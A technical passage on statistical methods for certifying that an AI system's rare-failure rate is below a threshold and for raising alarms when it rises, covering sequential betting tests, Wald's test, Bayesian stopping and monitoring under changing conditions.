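For rare failures, D is close to ε(1 − r + r ln r), where r = q/ε. The required number of answers is therefore 3.0/ε divided by 1 − r + r ln r. This divisor is 1 if the system never fails, 0.67 if q is a tenth of ε, and 0.15 if q is half of ε. The table shows the average number of answers needed for a certificate at four thresholds.

| Threshold ε | True rate 0 (3.0/ε) | True rate ε/10 (4.5/ε) | True rate ε/2 (19.5/ε) |
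|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,500 | 19,500 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 450,000 | 1.95 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 45 million | 195 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.5 billion | 19.5 billion |

At a million answers a day, collecting the observations in the first row takes between 4 and 28 minutes. The third row takes between one month and six and a half months, and the last takes between 8 and 53 years.

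The number of answers needed can differ widely from these averages by chance. A test aimed at ε/10 certifies a system with no failures after 3.3/ε answers, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and each failure adds another 2.6/ε. About 72% of systems with a true rate of ε/10 are certified without a failure. A test aimed at ε/2 needs 6.0/ε answers if there are no failures, but each failure adds only 1.4/ε. A system with a true rate of ε/2 fails about ten times, on average, before this test certifies it.

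The average number of answers needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. D is then roughly (ε − q)²/(2ε), so halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold quadruples the number needed. For the assistant with 80 failures per million and a threshold of 100, the average is 139/ε, or 1.4 million answers. With the first section's record of 80 failures in a million answers, even a gambler who had known the true rate from the start would have reached a wealth of only about 8.6, well short of 20.

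In practice, operators do not know q, and a test aimed at too low a rate bets too much. A test aimed at ε/10 tends to gain wealth only if the true rate is below about 39% of ε, so it will probably never certify a system that fails at half the threshold rate, even though that system is safely under the threshold. A test aimed at ε/2 tends to gain wealth at true rates up to about 72% of ε.

The same divergence determines the minimum number of answers needed to raise an alarm. If the true rate is twice the threshold, an alarm takes at least 7.8/ε answers on average. If it is ten times the threshold, the minimum average is about 0.2/ε. An operator can therefore detect a failure rate far above the threshold with far fewer answers than it takes to certify a good system.

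### A limit that no test can beat

The test in the table is Wald's sequential test. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that it needs the fewest observations, on average, of all tests with the same probabilities of error. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a more general lower bound. Suppose a test has at most probability α of ever certifying a system whose rate is ε or more, and is sure to certify a system with rate q eventually. Then

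$$E_q[\text{number of answers}]\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(q\,\|\,\varepsilon)}.$$

The proof treats the certificate as a piece of data. The certificate is issued with probability 1 under the true rate q and with probability at most α under the rate ε, so it provides at least ln(1/α) of evidence against ε. Each answer provides D of evidence on average, and the certificate cannot contain more evidence than the answers that led to it.

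This bound applies to every betting strategy, and to any Bayesian stopping rule (covered in the next section) that gives the same guarantee. The zero-failure test can finish sooner on average only because it stops without certifying some good systems. To need fewer observations, an operator has to make each one more informative, for example by testing situations in which failures are more common, and must then justify applying the result to ordinary use.

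A test that must work for every rate below ε, when the true rate is unknown, needs slightly more answers. Agrawal and colleagues show that as q approaches ε, the average number of answers must generally grow at least as fast as (1/D) ln ln(1/D). R. H. Farrell had found this for simpler cases in 1964. The ln ln(1/D) factor has the same origin as the log-log term in the width of a confidence sequence.

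Some popular methods cost far more than the minimum. Robbins's beta-binomial mixture with equal weights excludes ε after n clean answers once

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n<\frac{\alpha}{n+1}.$$

For a threshold of 10⁻³, this takes about 12,400 answers instead of 3,000. For 10⁻⁶, it takes 19.8 million instead of 3 million. The ratio grows as ε shrinks because the gambler spreads the starting money evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Only a millionth of the money is bet on rates below 10⁻⁶, and that millionth has to grow to 20 times the entire starting amount.

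An operator who only wants a certificate can avoid most of this waste. Howard and colleagues give a one-sided version of the mixture that puts all the weight on one side of the threshold. If the gambler spreads the money evenly over failure rates between 0 and ε, an operator who sees no failures gets a certificate after about 4.5/ε answers, for any ε. That is about 50% more answers than the rule of three requires, but one early failure no longer rules out a certificate.

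### Whether anyone can collect that much data before release

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software long before AI. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

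The 10¹⁰ hours follow from assuming a constant failure rate, but the number of copies tested is an assumption about the budget. Butler and Finelli wrote that budgets for testing such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies. With ten, the test would take 114,000 years.

Their more careful test distinguishes a mean life of 10¹⁰ hours from one of 10⁹ by waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. By their formula, a system passes if its third failure comes after more than 8.2 billion hours of combined running time, so testers who monitored the copies continuously could stop once they reached that total. The test would then take at most 93 years, which is still far too long to be practical.

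Butler and Finelli also examined combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together, independence would give a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹². But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence when failure rates are very low. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably find none. An operator who multiplies the miss rates of two safety filters on an AI system also assumes independence.

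Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not consider it excessive to require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, there is a chance of about 10% that at least one aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 will have such a failure over 30 years. They calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion, t hours without a failure give even odds of another t hours without one. Demonstrating a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion.

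The 10% figure implies that the whole fleet flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if the manufacturer could count every one of those hours, and nothing ever failed, the record would be only a tenth as long as Littlewood and Strigini's even odds require.

Their case rests on a judgement that other evidence cannot fill the gap. One source of such evidence is the development method's past record. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and one starts with no opinion about it, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, this is about 92%, far from near certainty. Littlewood and Strigini allow that formal proofs may eventually provide almost complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they knew of no such case at the time.

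Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, kept their main message but said that computing had changed the limits of what testing can show. Cheap, fast machines can now simulate enormous amounts of testing, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per use. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and readers can work it out from their formulas.

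*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound, since real cars will have fatal crashes, so they also calculated the miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x, so this takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

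A test with its mileage fixed in advance would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Wald's test for the same improvement would average 12.8 billion miles, but it would eventually certify every fleet that achieved the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock converted these calculated mileages into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The first would take 12.5 years and the second 400. They described this fleet as larger than any known fleet, and Google's had 55 cars. At the same rate, 10,000 cars would cover the first calculation's 275 million miles in under seven weeks. Their conclusion that test driving could not establish safety before release therefore depended on the size of fleets in 2016. A later section examines the mileage that driverless cars have accumulated since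 then.

How long it takes to gather enough observations depends on the type of failure as well as the size of the fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure calculation for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles, or two months of driving with the same 100 cars. Developers can therefore learn about minor failures early, but a low rate of minor failures does not prove a low rate of deadly ones.

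The assumption of a small fleet is weak for an AI assistant that runs on servers, because its operator can run thousands of copies at once. The operator can easily collect 300,000 test answers before release, which is enough to meet a failure-rate threshold of 10⁻⁵ if none fails. It is harder to find test questions that resemble real use and to score the answers, since people may be able to check only some of them.

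Running many copies also makes the assumption of a constant failure rate more important. In the formulas, a million copies running for an hour count the same as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that the first arrangement gives no confidence that any copy will run for a second hour without failing. They describe a program with a counter that overflows at its 65,536th use. After 65,535 successes, the rule of three would certify a failure rate below 1 in 21,000, yet the next use is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run without a failure for almost four years, until 29 February 2020. An AI agent that keeps a memory between tasks could have similar faults, and short tests of many fresh copies would not reveal them.

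### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A certificate bounds the total rate of everything the operator counts as a failure. Operators may also want to know whether a particular kind of failure could still be fairly common if it has never appeared in a million answers.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the largest probability among all the kinds that have not yet appeared. If there are M possible kinds, and the operator knows M in advance, the rule of three needs only a small change. Each kind gets a share α/M of the error budget, and with probability at least 1 − α every unseen kind has a rate below

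$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

This takes the usual 3.0/ε answers for one kind of failure, 7.6/ε for 100 kinds, and 12.2/ε for 10,000. Protection against a long list of possible failures therefore requires fairly few extra answers. Colombi and colleagues warn that replacing M, the total number of kinds, with the number still unseen breaks the guarantee, because the data determine which kinds are unseen.

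If the number of possible kinds of failure is unlimited, as it may be for a system that can write anything, no bound chosen before seeing the data is valid. A kind of failure that affects half of all answers has about a one in a million chance of not appearing in 20 answers. If there were ten million such kinds, about ten of them would not appear. Such a system would be unrealistic, however, and its millions of failures per answer would be obvious from the data at once.

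Colombi and colleagues bound the rate of every unseen kind of failure using the average number of failure kinds per answer, which the operator can estimate from the record. After n answers, the bound shrinks roughly like (ln n − ln ln n)/n, and they prove that no valid bound can shrink faster. If the assistant shows one kind of failure per 100 answers on average, then after a million answers their formula limits every unseen kind to about 10 per million, compared with 3 per million for a single kind named in advance. The formula assumes that different kinds of failure occur independently, which may not be true of an AI system in which one underlying fault causes several kinds.

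This bound applies to each unseen kind of failure separately. A thousand unseen kinds, each affecting 1 answer in 100,000, could together affect 1% of answers. Ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species and often estimate their combined probability, called the missing mass. No unseen kind can be more common than the missing mass, but an estimate of it can be wrong, and it does not distinguish one fairly common failure from a thousand very rare ones.

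The difference between the missing mass and the largest unseen probability affects when to stop looking. In one set of simulations with 1,500 species, Colombi and colleagues set out to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. A standard ecological rule stops when the estimated missing mass falls below 1%. In most scenarios without a long tail of rare species, it almost always stopped before finding all the target species. Rules based on the largest unseen probability kept the rate of this error within 5%.

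The simulations also included labelling errors that created false new species. With enough of these errors, sampling under the missing-mass rule may never stop, because apparently new species keep turning up. A judge that often mislabels known kinds of failure as new ones could have the same effect on an AI audit.

The data-dependent bounds are valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but the stopping rule checks them after every sample and stops at the first favourable result. The proofs do not cover this continuous checking, although the error rate stayed within the limit in the simulations. The simple bound with known M avoids the problem because the operator can calculate the stopping point before collecting any data.

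### What an average can hide

A low overall failure rate is compatible with a very high rate for some users. If a group accounts for a share w of all answers and has a failure rate of p_g, it contributes w × p_g to the overall rate. A certificate that the overall rate is below ε therefore guarantees only that

$$p_g<\frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a group that accounts for 1 in 1,000 answers could have a failure rate of almost 10%. If the group accounts for 1 in 10,000 answers, the certificate doesn't limit its failure rate, and every answer it receives could be wrong. Such a group might consist of people who ask about a rare disease or write in an uncommon language.

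More data from the same mixture makes the overall estimate more precise but does not remove this problem, so the operator has to count the group's answers separately. A certificate for the group needs at least 3/ε answers from that group, or 3/(wε) answers in total. For the group with 1 in 1,000 answers, the total is 30 million, which takes a month of traffic instead of 43 minutes. Certifying 100 groups within a single error budget of 5% takes about 7.6/ε clean answers from each. The operator has to fix the groups, like the definition of a failure, before looking at the data.

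The overall rate also depends on who uses the system. Suppose the group that receives 1 in 1,000 answers has a failure rate of 5%, and nobody else sees a failure. The overall rate is 50 per million, half the threshold, so the assistant should be certified. If the group's share grows to 1 in 100 answers, the rate rises to 500 per million, although the assistant has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites and that they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another.

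## One failure record read by five statistical methods

An operator has scored 100,000 answers and found 2 failures. The observed rate is a fifth of the threshold ε, which is 1 in 10,000. Whether this record justifies a certificate depends on the statistical method and on what the operator planned beforehand. We again assume a constant failure rate p, independent answers, correct scores and an error budget of 5%.

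### The five readings

Suppose first that the operator decided in advance to score exactly 100,000 answers and look once. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact interval for this case in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate at which so few failures would have a probability of only 5%. If 100,000 answers contain μ failures on average, the probability of two or fewer is very nearly

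$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\right).$$

This is 5% at μ = 6.3, so the upper bound is 6.3 in 100,000 and the operator may issue a certificate.

An operator who scheduled ten looks, one every 10,000 answers, and split the error budget evenly has 0.5% for each look. The formula gives 0.5% at μ = 9.3, so the bound at the last look is 9.3 in 100,000. That is just low enough for a certificate, but a third failure would have raised the bound to 11.0. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, use the same even split to decide when a medical risk model has enough data behind its referral decisions. They do not claim the split is valid outside the planned schedule, and they suggest a confidence sequence for closer monitoring.

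A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about p before the data arrive, and updates it to a posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior puts 95% of its probability below 6.3 in 100,000 and 99.7% below the threshold. The 95% bound matches the Clopper–Pearson bound because the Clopper–Pearson method always needs just one more observation than the uniform prior to reach the same bound, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*.

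The next method uses a gambler who bets that the failure rate is below ε, with bets sized for a true rate of ε/10. The 99,998 successes multiply the gambler's wealth by about 8,100, and each of the two failures divides it by 10, leaving 81 times the starting stake. A certificate requires only 20 times the stake, and the operator could have issued it by answer 84,500 at the latest. If the gambler bets against every candidate rate in the same way, with bets sized for a tenth of that rate, the upper bound on the failure rate is 8.4 in 100,000.

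Robbins's beta-binomial mixture with equal weights gives an upper bound of 20 in 100,000. That is twice the threshold, so the operator gets no certificate.

| Method | Upper bound per 100,000 | Certificate? | Permitted looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.3 | Yes | One, at 100,000 answers |
| Even split over ten looks | 9.3 | Yes | The ten scheduled ones |
| Bayesian posterior, uniform prior | 6.3 | Yes | Any, for those who accept the prior |
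| Wealth process aimed at ε/10 | 8.4 | Yes | Any |
| Robbins's mixture, equal weights | 20 | No | Any |

### Why two anytime-valid methods disagree

The wealth process and Robbins's mixture both limit the chance of ever issuing a false certificate to 5%. They give different results here because their gamblers spread the starting money differently. In the wealth process, the gambler bets all of it on a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, close to the observed rate. In Robbins's mixture, the gambler bets only a ten-thousandth of it on rates below the threshold ε. On this record that small share grows about 44-fold, but almost all the rest is lost, so total wealth falls from 1 to 0.0044. A gambler who had spread the money evenly over only the rates below ε would have ended with 44, enough for a certificate.

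The mixture's losses come mostly at the start. In *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals*, Wills, Knill and colleagues (2017) prove that its wealth equals that of a gambler who estimates the failure rate before each answer as (failures + 1)/(answers + 2) and bets as if the estimate were true. The estimate is 1/2 before the first answer, 1/3 after one success and 1/4 after two. Each of these early successes loses the gambler money because a success is more likely at the threshold rate than at the estimated rate.

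Aiming at a low rate also carries a risk. If the record had contained five failures, all early, the process aimed at ε/10 would have ended with a wealth of 0.08. An analyst with no idea of the rate might prefer the equal-weight mixture because it gives a usable interval even for a system that fails 30% of the time.

The operator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the data. Running both and reporting the better result can raise the chance of a false certificate to up to 10%, since each method has its own 5% chance. Choosing the bet afterwards is even worse, because in an endless stream from a system that fails at exactly the threshold rate, the best bet in hindsight will almost surely pass a wealth of 20 at some point. For this record, the best bet aims at 2 in 100,000 and would have produced a wealth of 119. An operator who cannot decide between the methods can split the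 starting money equally between them. Here the combined wealth would be about 40, which is still enough for the certificate.

Wills and colleagues also measured how much precision the equal-weight mixture loses. They compared its bound's distance from the observed rate with that of the exact bound for a fixed number of trials. For an observed rate of 50% after a million trials, they report that the mixture's distance is less than twice the exact one at error probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. Calculating the bounds directly gives ratios of 2.04 and 1.7, so the first is slightly more than double. At the 5% used here, the ratio is 2.7. For 2 failures in 100,000 answers, it is 4.1, because the mixture puts so little of its weight on low rates.

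Wills and colleagues conclude that the exact method is always preferable when trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, and the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the number is fixed but conditions may shift, they suggest estimating the rate from the first part of the data and betting on that estimate for the rest. The ratio of the resulting bound to the exact bound then stops growing with the number of trials.

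### Wald's test and its use on AI agents

The wealth process aimed at ε/10 descends from Wald's sequential probability ratio test and tracks the same likelihood ratio. His test has a lower limit as well as an upper one, so it can also end with a rejection of the system. If β is the accepted probability of rejecting a system whose rate is ε/10, the limits are approximately

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

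With α at 5% and β at 10%, the operator certifies the system if the likelihood ratio reaches 18 and rejects it if the ratio falls to about 0.11. The lower limit reduces the data needed to reject poor systems. Without it, the operator can keep testing indefinitely, and the upper limit is 1/α, or 20.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents to check whether an update has made them worse. One example compares a pass rate of 90% with a pass rate of 80%, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test would need. The paper states 34 for the agent that has got worse, but its own formula gives 54.

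In experiments with four language models and three kinds of task, Wald's test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But the pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop to detect, and the reduction shows only how soon the test stops when every trial passes. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing 22 trials in a row, so such a run is weak evidence about failure rates below 10%. Bhardwaj also reports that a method comparing the agents' tool use, output length and other behaviour had an 86% chance of detecting changes, but those changes were not failures.

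### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Suppose the operator had planned to stop at the second failure, and it came at answer 100,000. The record would be the same, but the exact upper bound would be 4.7 in 100,000 instead of 6.3. Under this plan, a record at least this good means at most one failure in the first 99,999 answers, which is less likely than at most two in 100,000. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a similar example from physics, in which one team measures a detector's efficiency over a fixed number of events and another stops after a fixed number of detections.

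A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. In each case the probability of the data is p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸ times a factor that does not depend on p and cancels in the posterior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this idea, the stopping rule principle, to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. Barnard argued that an experimenter's intentions exist only in the experimenter's head, so people judging the results cannot inspect them.

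Leonard Savage heard the argument from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous. By the time of the debate in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962), he could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right". Armitage asked him whether a Bayesian who sampled long enough could be sure of reaching any desired conclusion. Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine.

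He gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls with replacement, hoping to make the first possibility look at least ten times as well supported as the second. They succeed once they have drawn red three more times than black. If the urn holds three black balls, the chance that they ever succeed is only 1 in 27. In general, the chance of multiplying the odds in favour of a false claim by ten is at most 1 in 10, however long the sampling goes on. Ville's inequality sets the same limit on a gambler's chance of multiplying their wealth by ten through fair bets.

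If the prior correctly describes the mix of systems an operator tests, and the operator certifies a system only when its posterior probability of meeting the threshold is at least 95%, then in the long run no more than 5% of certificates will be false on average. This holds even if the operator uses the data in any way to decide when to stop each test.

### The frequentist reply

These Bayesian guarantees are averages over the prior, and the error rate can be much higher for particular values of p. Savage conceded that if the true value lies just on one side of a boundary, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince the Bayesian that it lies on the other. He did not mind, because a Bayesian with a broad prior was already confident that the value was not that close to the boundary. David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the issue. Another participant, I. J. Good, warned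 that a prior that seems reasonable for an experiment of moderate size may be unsuitable for a very large one.

This concession matters a great deal for rare failures. The uniform prior assigns a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to rates between one and two times the threshold, yet an operator may well face a system whose failure rate is slightly above the threshold. If the true rate is exactly ε and the operator checks the posterior after every answer, the chance of a false certificate within 100,000 answers is about 12%, and it rises to 100% if checking continues forever. With either anytime-valid method, the chance never exceeds 5%.

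The frequentist guarantee is also incomplete, because it does not limit the share of certificates that are false. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which one is good and 99 fail at exactly the threshold rate. A method that always certifies the good system and wrongly certifies 5% of the others, the most the guarantee allows, will issue about six certificates, about five of them false. Estimating that share requires some judgement about how common good systems are, which a prior supplies.

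Robbins's mixture offers both kinds of protection. Pace and Salvan show that it keeps every rate whose posterior density is at least α times its prior density. For our record, it uses the same uniform prior and posterior as the Bayesian bound of 6.3, and it does not depend on the stopping rule either. But it excludes a rate only when the posterior density is below a twentieth of the prior density, which gives a higher bound of 20 in 100,000. The posterior probability that p exceeds this bound is only about 1 in 2 million, compared with 5% for the ordinary Bayesian bound.

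*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that the stopping rule can also affect a Bayesian result if the analyst derives an "objective" prior from the design of the experiment. With Harold Jeffreys's widely used rule for choosing such priors, for example, the upper bound is 5.5 in 100,000 if the operator planned to collect 100,000 answers and 4.7 in 100,000 if the operator planned to stop at the second failure.

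The UK AI Security Institute has built Bayesian stopping into a tool for testing language models. The tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), stops testing once a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 5 percentage points, it skipped between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in each of nine settings, and its scores differed from the full-run scores by at most 2.2 points. Stopping when an estimate is precise is less likely to mislead than stopping when it is favourable, but agreement with a full run does not measure how often a certificate would be false.

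When a model's success rate appears to be below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point. This delays stopping when successes are rare, as they may be in tests for dangerous abilities. But 1 percentage point is still 100 times our threshold, so an operator concerned with rare failures would need a much smaller target width.

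### What to require after a failure

Littlewood and Wright studied a case in which testing had to stop after a failure. A power company volunteered to use statistical testing to show its regulator that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If a failure occurred, engineers would have to find and remove the fault, and the regulator would then have to decide how long the next test should be.

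Repeating the original test gives no credit for successes before the failure, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the failure itself, which may be a sign of poor software. Littlewood and Wright therefore kept the whole record and calculated how many demands it must contain in total. It needs 4,603 demands with no failures, 6,636 with one and 8,403 with two. After a failure on the first demand, the repaired system must complete 6,635 more without another. After a failure on the 1,000th it must complete 5,636, and after a failure on the 4,603rd, 2,033.

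They disliked the last result because a failed test should not make the next one easier. They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, for example a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. A clean record still needs about 4,600 demands, but the total rises to 9,229 with one failure and 13,855 with two. Even a failure at the end of the first test now makes the next test slightly longer than the first. A prediction also depends on how high the failure rate might be, whereas a 99% bound allows a 1% chance that the rate exceeds the limit by any amount.

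The stricter rule, based on prediction, also controls the error from repeated testing much better. Suppose the failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000 despite the repairs. The system then has a 1% chance of passing the first test under the rule based on a 99% bound, and about a 2.7% chance of passing at least one of the first five. Under the prediction rule, its chance of ever passing is about 1.05%.

Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for removing a fault because the fault might have contributed very little to the failure rate. They acknowledged that a repair could also introduce a new and worse fault, which neither rule accounts for.

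## What can be promised when conditions change

The calculations so far assumed that the failure rate never changes. In deployment, new users arrive, existing users ask new things, and operators edit the system. An AI agent's actions can also depend on its earlier ones. From here on, pₜ is the probability that answer t fails, given everything that has happened up to then, and it may differ from one answer to the next. We still assume that someone scores every answer correctly. Alarms remain almost as reliable when the failure rate can change, but certificates mean much less.

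### The fixed rate, the running average and the current rate

Under constant conditions there is one fixed rate, p, and every statement is about it. Once the rate can move, an operator has to choose between two other targets. The running average rate after t answers is

$$\bar p_t=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_t}{t},$$

and the current rate is pₜ itself. Suppose an assistant never fails in its first 900,000 answers and then fails once per 1,000 answers for the next 100,000. Its running average is then exactly 1 in 10,000, while its current rate is ten times as high.

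The running average of the failure rate is much easier to estimate than the current rate. The difference between the number of failures and the sum of the true failure probabilities has an expected change of zero at every answer, however the rates move. But only one answer is drawn at the current rate, so to learn about it from other answers, an operator has to assume something about how their failure rates are related to it.

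*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) describes the problem as a game in which "reality" picks each probability freely, even after seeing the other players' moves. The paper compares weather and sports forecasters and separates a weak claim about the average from a strong claim about every moment. For failures, the weak claim is that the running average has never exceeded the threshold ε, and the strong claim is that the current rate has never exceeded it. The strong claim implies the weak one, so evidence against the weak claim also counts against the strong one. But a short burst of failures can refute the strong claim while the average stays below ε.

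### Why changing bets do not track an average

The adaptive betting intervals described earlier are valid for a fixed rate but not for a running average. Suppose odd-numbered answers fail 20% of the time and even-numbered answers never fail, so the running average is exactly 10% after every even-numbered answer. A gambler who notices the pattern can skip the odd answers and bet on success with λ = 0.5 on the even ones. Each even answer multiplies wealth by 1.05, so wealth is sure to pass 20 by answer 124. The gambler has then wrongly ruled out an average of 10% or more.

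Most betting rules have a milder version of the same effect. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* shows this for a simplified version of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's interval, whose centre is a mean of the scores, each weighted in proportion to the bet placed on it. The weights do no harm if the rate is constant, but if it drifts while the bets shrink, the interval follows an average that gives too much weight to the early answers.

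The empirical-Bernstein bound of Howard and colleagues avoids this. Let ẑᵢ be a prediction of score zᵢ made from earlier scores, and let ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. For any λ from 0 up to but not including 1, the quantity

$$\exp\{\lambda(z_i-p_i)-\psi(\lambda)(z_i-\hat z_i)^2\}$$

has an expected value of at most 1, whatever pᵢ is. If λ stays the same, the product of these factors over t answers is

$$\exp\{\lambda t(\hat p_t-\bar p_t)-\psi(\lambda)V_t\},$$

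where p̂ₜ is the observed rate and Vₜ is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The individual rates have disappeared, leaving only their average. Ville's inequality then gives a lower bound that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\bar p_t>\hat p_t-\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\psi(\lambda)V_t}{\lambda t}.$$

Stitching or a mixture over many values of λ keeps the bound reasonably tight at every sample size. Better predictions also narrow the interval, which remains valid even when the predictions are poor.

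The closed-form bound in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* also tracks a moving average, and it was the tightest such formula in the paper's comparisons up to about a million observations. It is less suited to rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the paper's formula gives a long-run width about four times that given by the formula for a known variance.

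Constant bets are an exception when scores can only be 0 or 1. The chance of n successes in a row is the product of the n success probabilities, and for a given average this product is largest when they are all equal. The rule of three therefore still holds for the running average. After 29,956 answers without a failure, an operator may conclude that the average failure rate over those answers was below 1 in 10,000, even if the rate varied. The same reasoning covers Wald's test with a fixed bet.

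### Comparing use with the period before release

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the alarm described in the first section to monitor the running average. It goes off when Lₜ, a lower bound on that average during deployment, exceeds U by more than the tolerance, where U is an upper bound computed from a fixed-size sample scored before release. Each bound gets half of the error budget.

If the running average has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. The chance that U is too low is at most 2.5%, and so is the chance that Lₜ is ever too high, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Operators can also express the tolerance as a percentage increase, or replace U plus the tolerance with a fixed threshold. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts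 from the same rule and calls it supervised risk monitoring.

When answers came from one unchanging source, Podkopaev and Ramdas could use betting for both bounds. When the failure rate varies during deployment, they still use betting for U but switch to an empirical-Bernstein mixture for Lₜ, the only one of the bounds they compared that remains valid. They assume that answers are independent, but Howard and colleagues' theorem does not need this assumption if each rate in the average is conditional on the past, as it is here.

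The sample scored before release limits how small a rise the alarm can detect. If 30,000 test answers contain no failures, U, the upper bound on the failure rate before release, is about 1.2 in 10,000 at the 2.5% level. While the live average is below U, the alarm can go off only by error, even if the true rate before release was zero. A fixed threshold avoids this limit and lets the operator use the whole error budget on the live data.

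Podkopaev and Ramdas chose to track failures because many changes in the data are harmless. A wave of flu, for example, changes the mix of patients a diagnostic model is used on but may not make it less accurate. One alternative is a conformal test martingale, the wealth of a gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. It can grow when conditions change even if the failure rate does not. It also can't detect conditions that were bad from the first day and stay that way, and its value can fall again once new conditions have lasted long enough to look normal.

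### Testing whether the current rate ever exceeded the threshold

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the strong claim that pₜ ≤ ε at every moment. The gambler bets on failure, as in the alarm described earlier. Given the past, answer t multiplies the gambler's wealth by an expected factor of 1 + λₜ(pₜ − ε). This factor is at most 1 whenever pₜ ≤ ε, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm to α.

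The proof does not require the answers to be independent or the rate to be constant. The rate can vary anywhere below ε, and it can depend on earlier failures or on what the agent stored in memory last week. Changing the bets is harmless here, unlike with the running average, because the claim limits the failure rate on each answer, so no pattern of bets can have a positive expected gain.

When the alarm goes off, the operator may conclude that the current rate was above ε at some time since monitoring began, but not when, and the rate may have fallen since. Timans and colleagues also prove that the test eventually detects a violation if the rate is above ε at all but finitely many answers. In practice, the excess has to stay large enough for the gambler to profit from it. The test can easily miss a brief rise. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the rate rises to ten times that for only 100 answers,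 there is a 90% chance that none of them fails.

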